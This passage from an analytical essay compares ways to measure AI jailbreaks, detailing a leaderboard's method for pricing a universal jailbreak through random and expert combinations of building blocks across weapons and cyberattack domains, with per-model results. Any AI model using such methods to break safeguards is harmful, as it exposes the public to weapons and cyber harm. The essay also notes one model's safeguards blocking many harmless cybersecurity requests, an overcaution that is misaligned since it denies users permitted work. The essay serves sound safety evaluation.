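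The argument against relying on breadth is that an attacker needs only one way to get a dangerous result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous if they affect high-risk domains. In cybersecurity, a jailbreak that works on only one request might be enough if the reply reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software, since that flaw could affect millions of computers.

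Anthropic partly accepts this argument, since assessors can raise the level of such a jailbreak. The remaining disagreement is largely about which kind of harm is more typical. Breadth is a good guide to danger when attackers need the model repeatedly, but a poor one when a single reply supplies the information they lack.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI extends the weakest-point argument to whole models. It argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the most vulnerable capable model within reach. If weaker models really could match what Amazon got from Fable 5, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. But when only one model has a capability, attackers can't get it from another, so only that model's safeguards matter.

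### Pricing a dependable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

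The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. These are the results from July 2026:

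| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks from expert choices (of 500) | Average cost per universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding one for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

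The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random combinations and the expert's did best in almost exactly the same domains (a correlation of 0.93). The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. This suggests that a developer can use a low-effort random search to find where a model is weak, but that the search underestimates how broadly a skilled person could exploit the weakness.

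The last two columns use different methods. The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first that works:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

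Suppose an attempt costs five cents. The attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The 10% that survive get 95 more attempts, for an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. If 20 combinations in 1,000 work, the attacker has to test about 50 to find one that works, which costs $43.75. A redundancy factor of 2 doubles the estimate to $87.50.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful combinations share many building blocks. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten different weaknesses is more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness. This holds for a developer's repairs, since one patch might remove all ten versions. The reasoning fits the formula's attacker less well, because that attacker picks combinations at random and is equally likely to hit one of the successful ones whether or not they resemble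 each other.

FAR.AI's headline comparison of $58 with more than $14,000 mixes the two methods. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, the first method gives an average of $24, while the second gives an estimate of $206 for finding one. With the second method throughout, the strongest models still cost about 140 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 in its cheapest domain, chemical weapons, but only about 24 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for cyberattacks. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

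Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both get the $14,200 figure for biological weapons because the random search found no universal jailbreak for either. The figure is only a lower limit, so it can't show which model is stronger. Judging errors may help explain why the search found none. Compared with human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the successes of every biological jailbreak, even one that worked on all 72 requests would appear to work on only about 67% and would fail the 75% test. The miss rate is probably lower for some jailbreaks, because the expert's choices did produce ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results are weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

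Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's replies and often work best against strong safeguards. On 3 August, within a week of the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 either, although Franco's adaptive attacks produced confirmed jailbreaks of that model in all ten categories of harm. A model can have many weaknesses but none that an attacker can use reliably across a domain.

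Another way to measure the effort a jailbreak takes is to count the hours a skilled person needs. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, reported that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This measure includes the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI's estimate leaves out, but it depends on who does the testing and is harder for someone else to reproduce.

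The July results also predate the current models. Gray Swan's success rates cover GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but they don't show whether any single technique works reliably, so nobody can calculate FAR.AI's price from them.

### Which measure suits which decision

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers might find later, but severity scales rate only jailbreaks that someone has already found. The money or hours needed to find a universal jailbreak are more useful because they indicate what kind of attacker could succeed. Measuring this effort can't reveal a narrow jailbreak that unlocks a unique capability, so the company should also search hard for the few outputs that would be dangerous on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, which gives people outside the company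 a chance to measure the effort and search for those outputs.

When deciding whether to recall a model, capability gain matters more than breadth. Officials who receive a report like Amazon's could try the same task on other available models and the same technique on other tasks. If the other models do equally well, a recall deprives defenders of a useful tool and does little to hinder attackers. If only one model can do something very dangerous, even a narrow jailbreak could justify suspending that model until the developer has a patch. Whether the 12 June order was reasonable depends partly on what officials knew that day, which is unclear from public accounts.

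Severity and breadth both help developers decide what to patch first, because fixing a broad technique can protect against many harms at once. But Resilient Cyber warns against relying on a severity score alone. It cites research that found choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. Developers also need to know whether anyone is using the jailbreak and what the model can access. The same jailbreak is far more urgent to fix in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

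A severity score also doesn't help if nobody reads the report. Barton-Cooper describes sending a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025, along with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. If a technique works on several companies' models, 0DIN's count of affected companies shows how many need a warning.

To compare models, testers should give all of them the same attacks under the same conditions and report each domain separately. FAR.AI's price is good for identifying models that are easy to break, but it can't separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI found nothing on either. Buyers also need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests, which Artificial Analysis includes in its index but FAR.AI's price doesn't reflect. This matters especially for Fable 5, whose safeguards deliberately block many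 harmless cybersecurity requests. Severity scores are a poor basis for comparing models because they rate individual jailbreaks, and a model's total would largely depend on how many people had looked for them.
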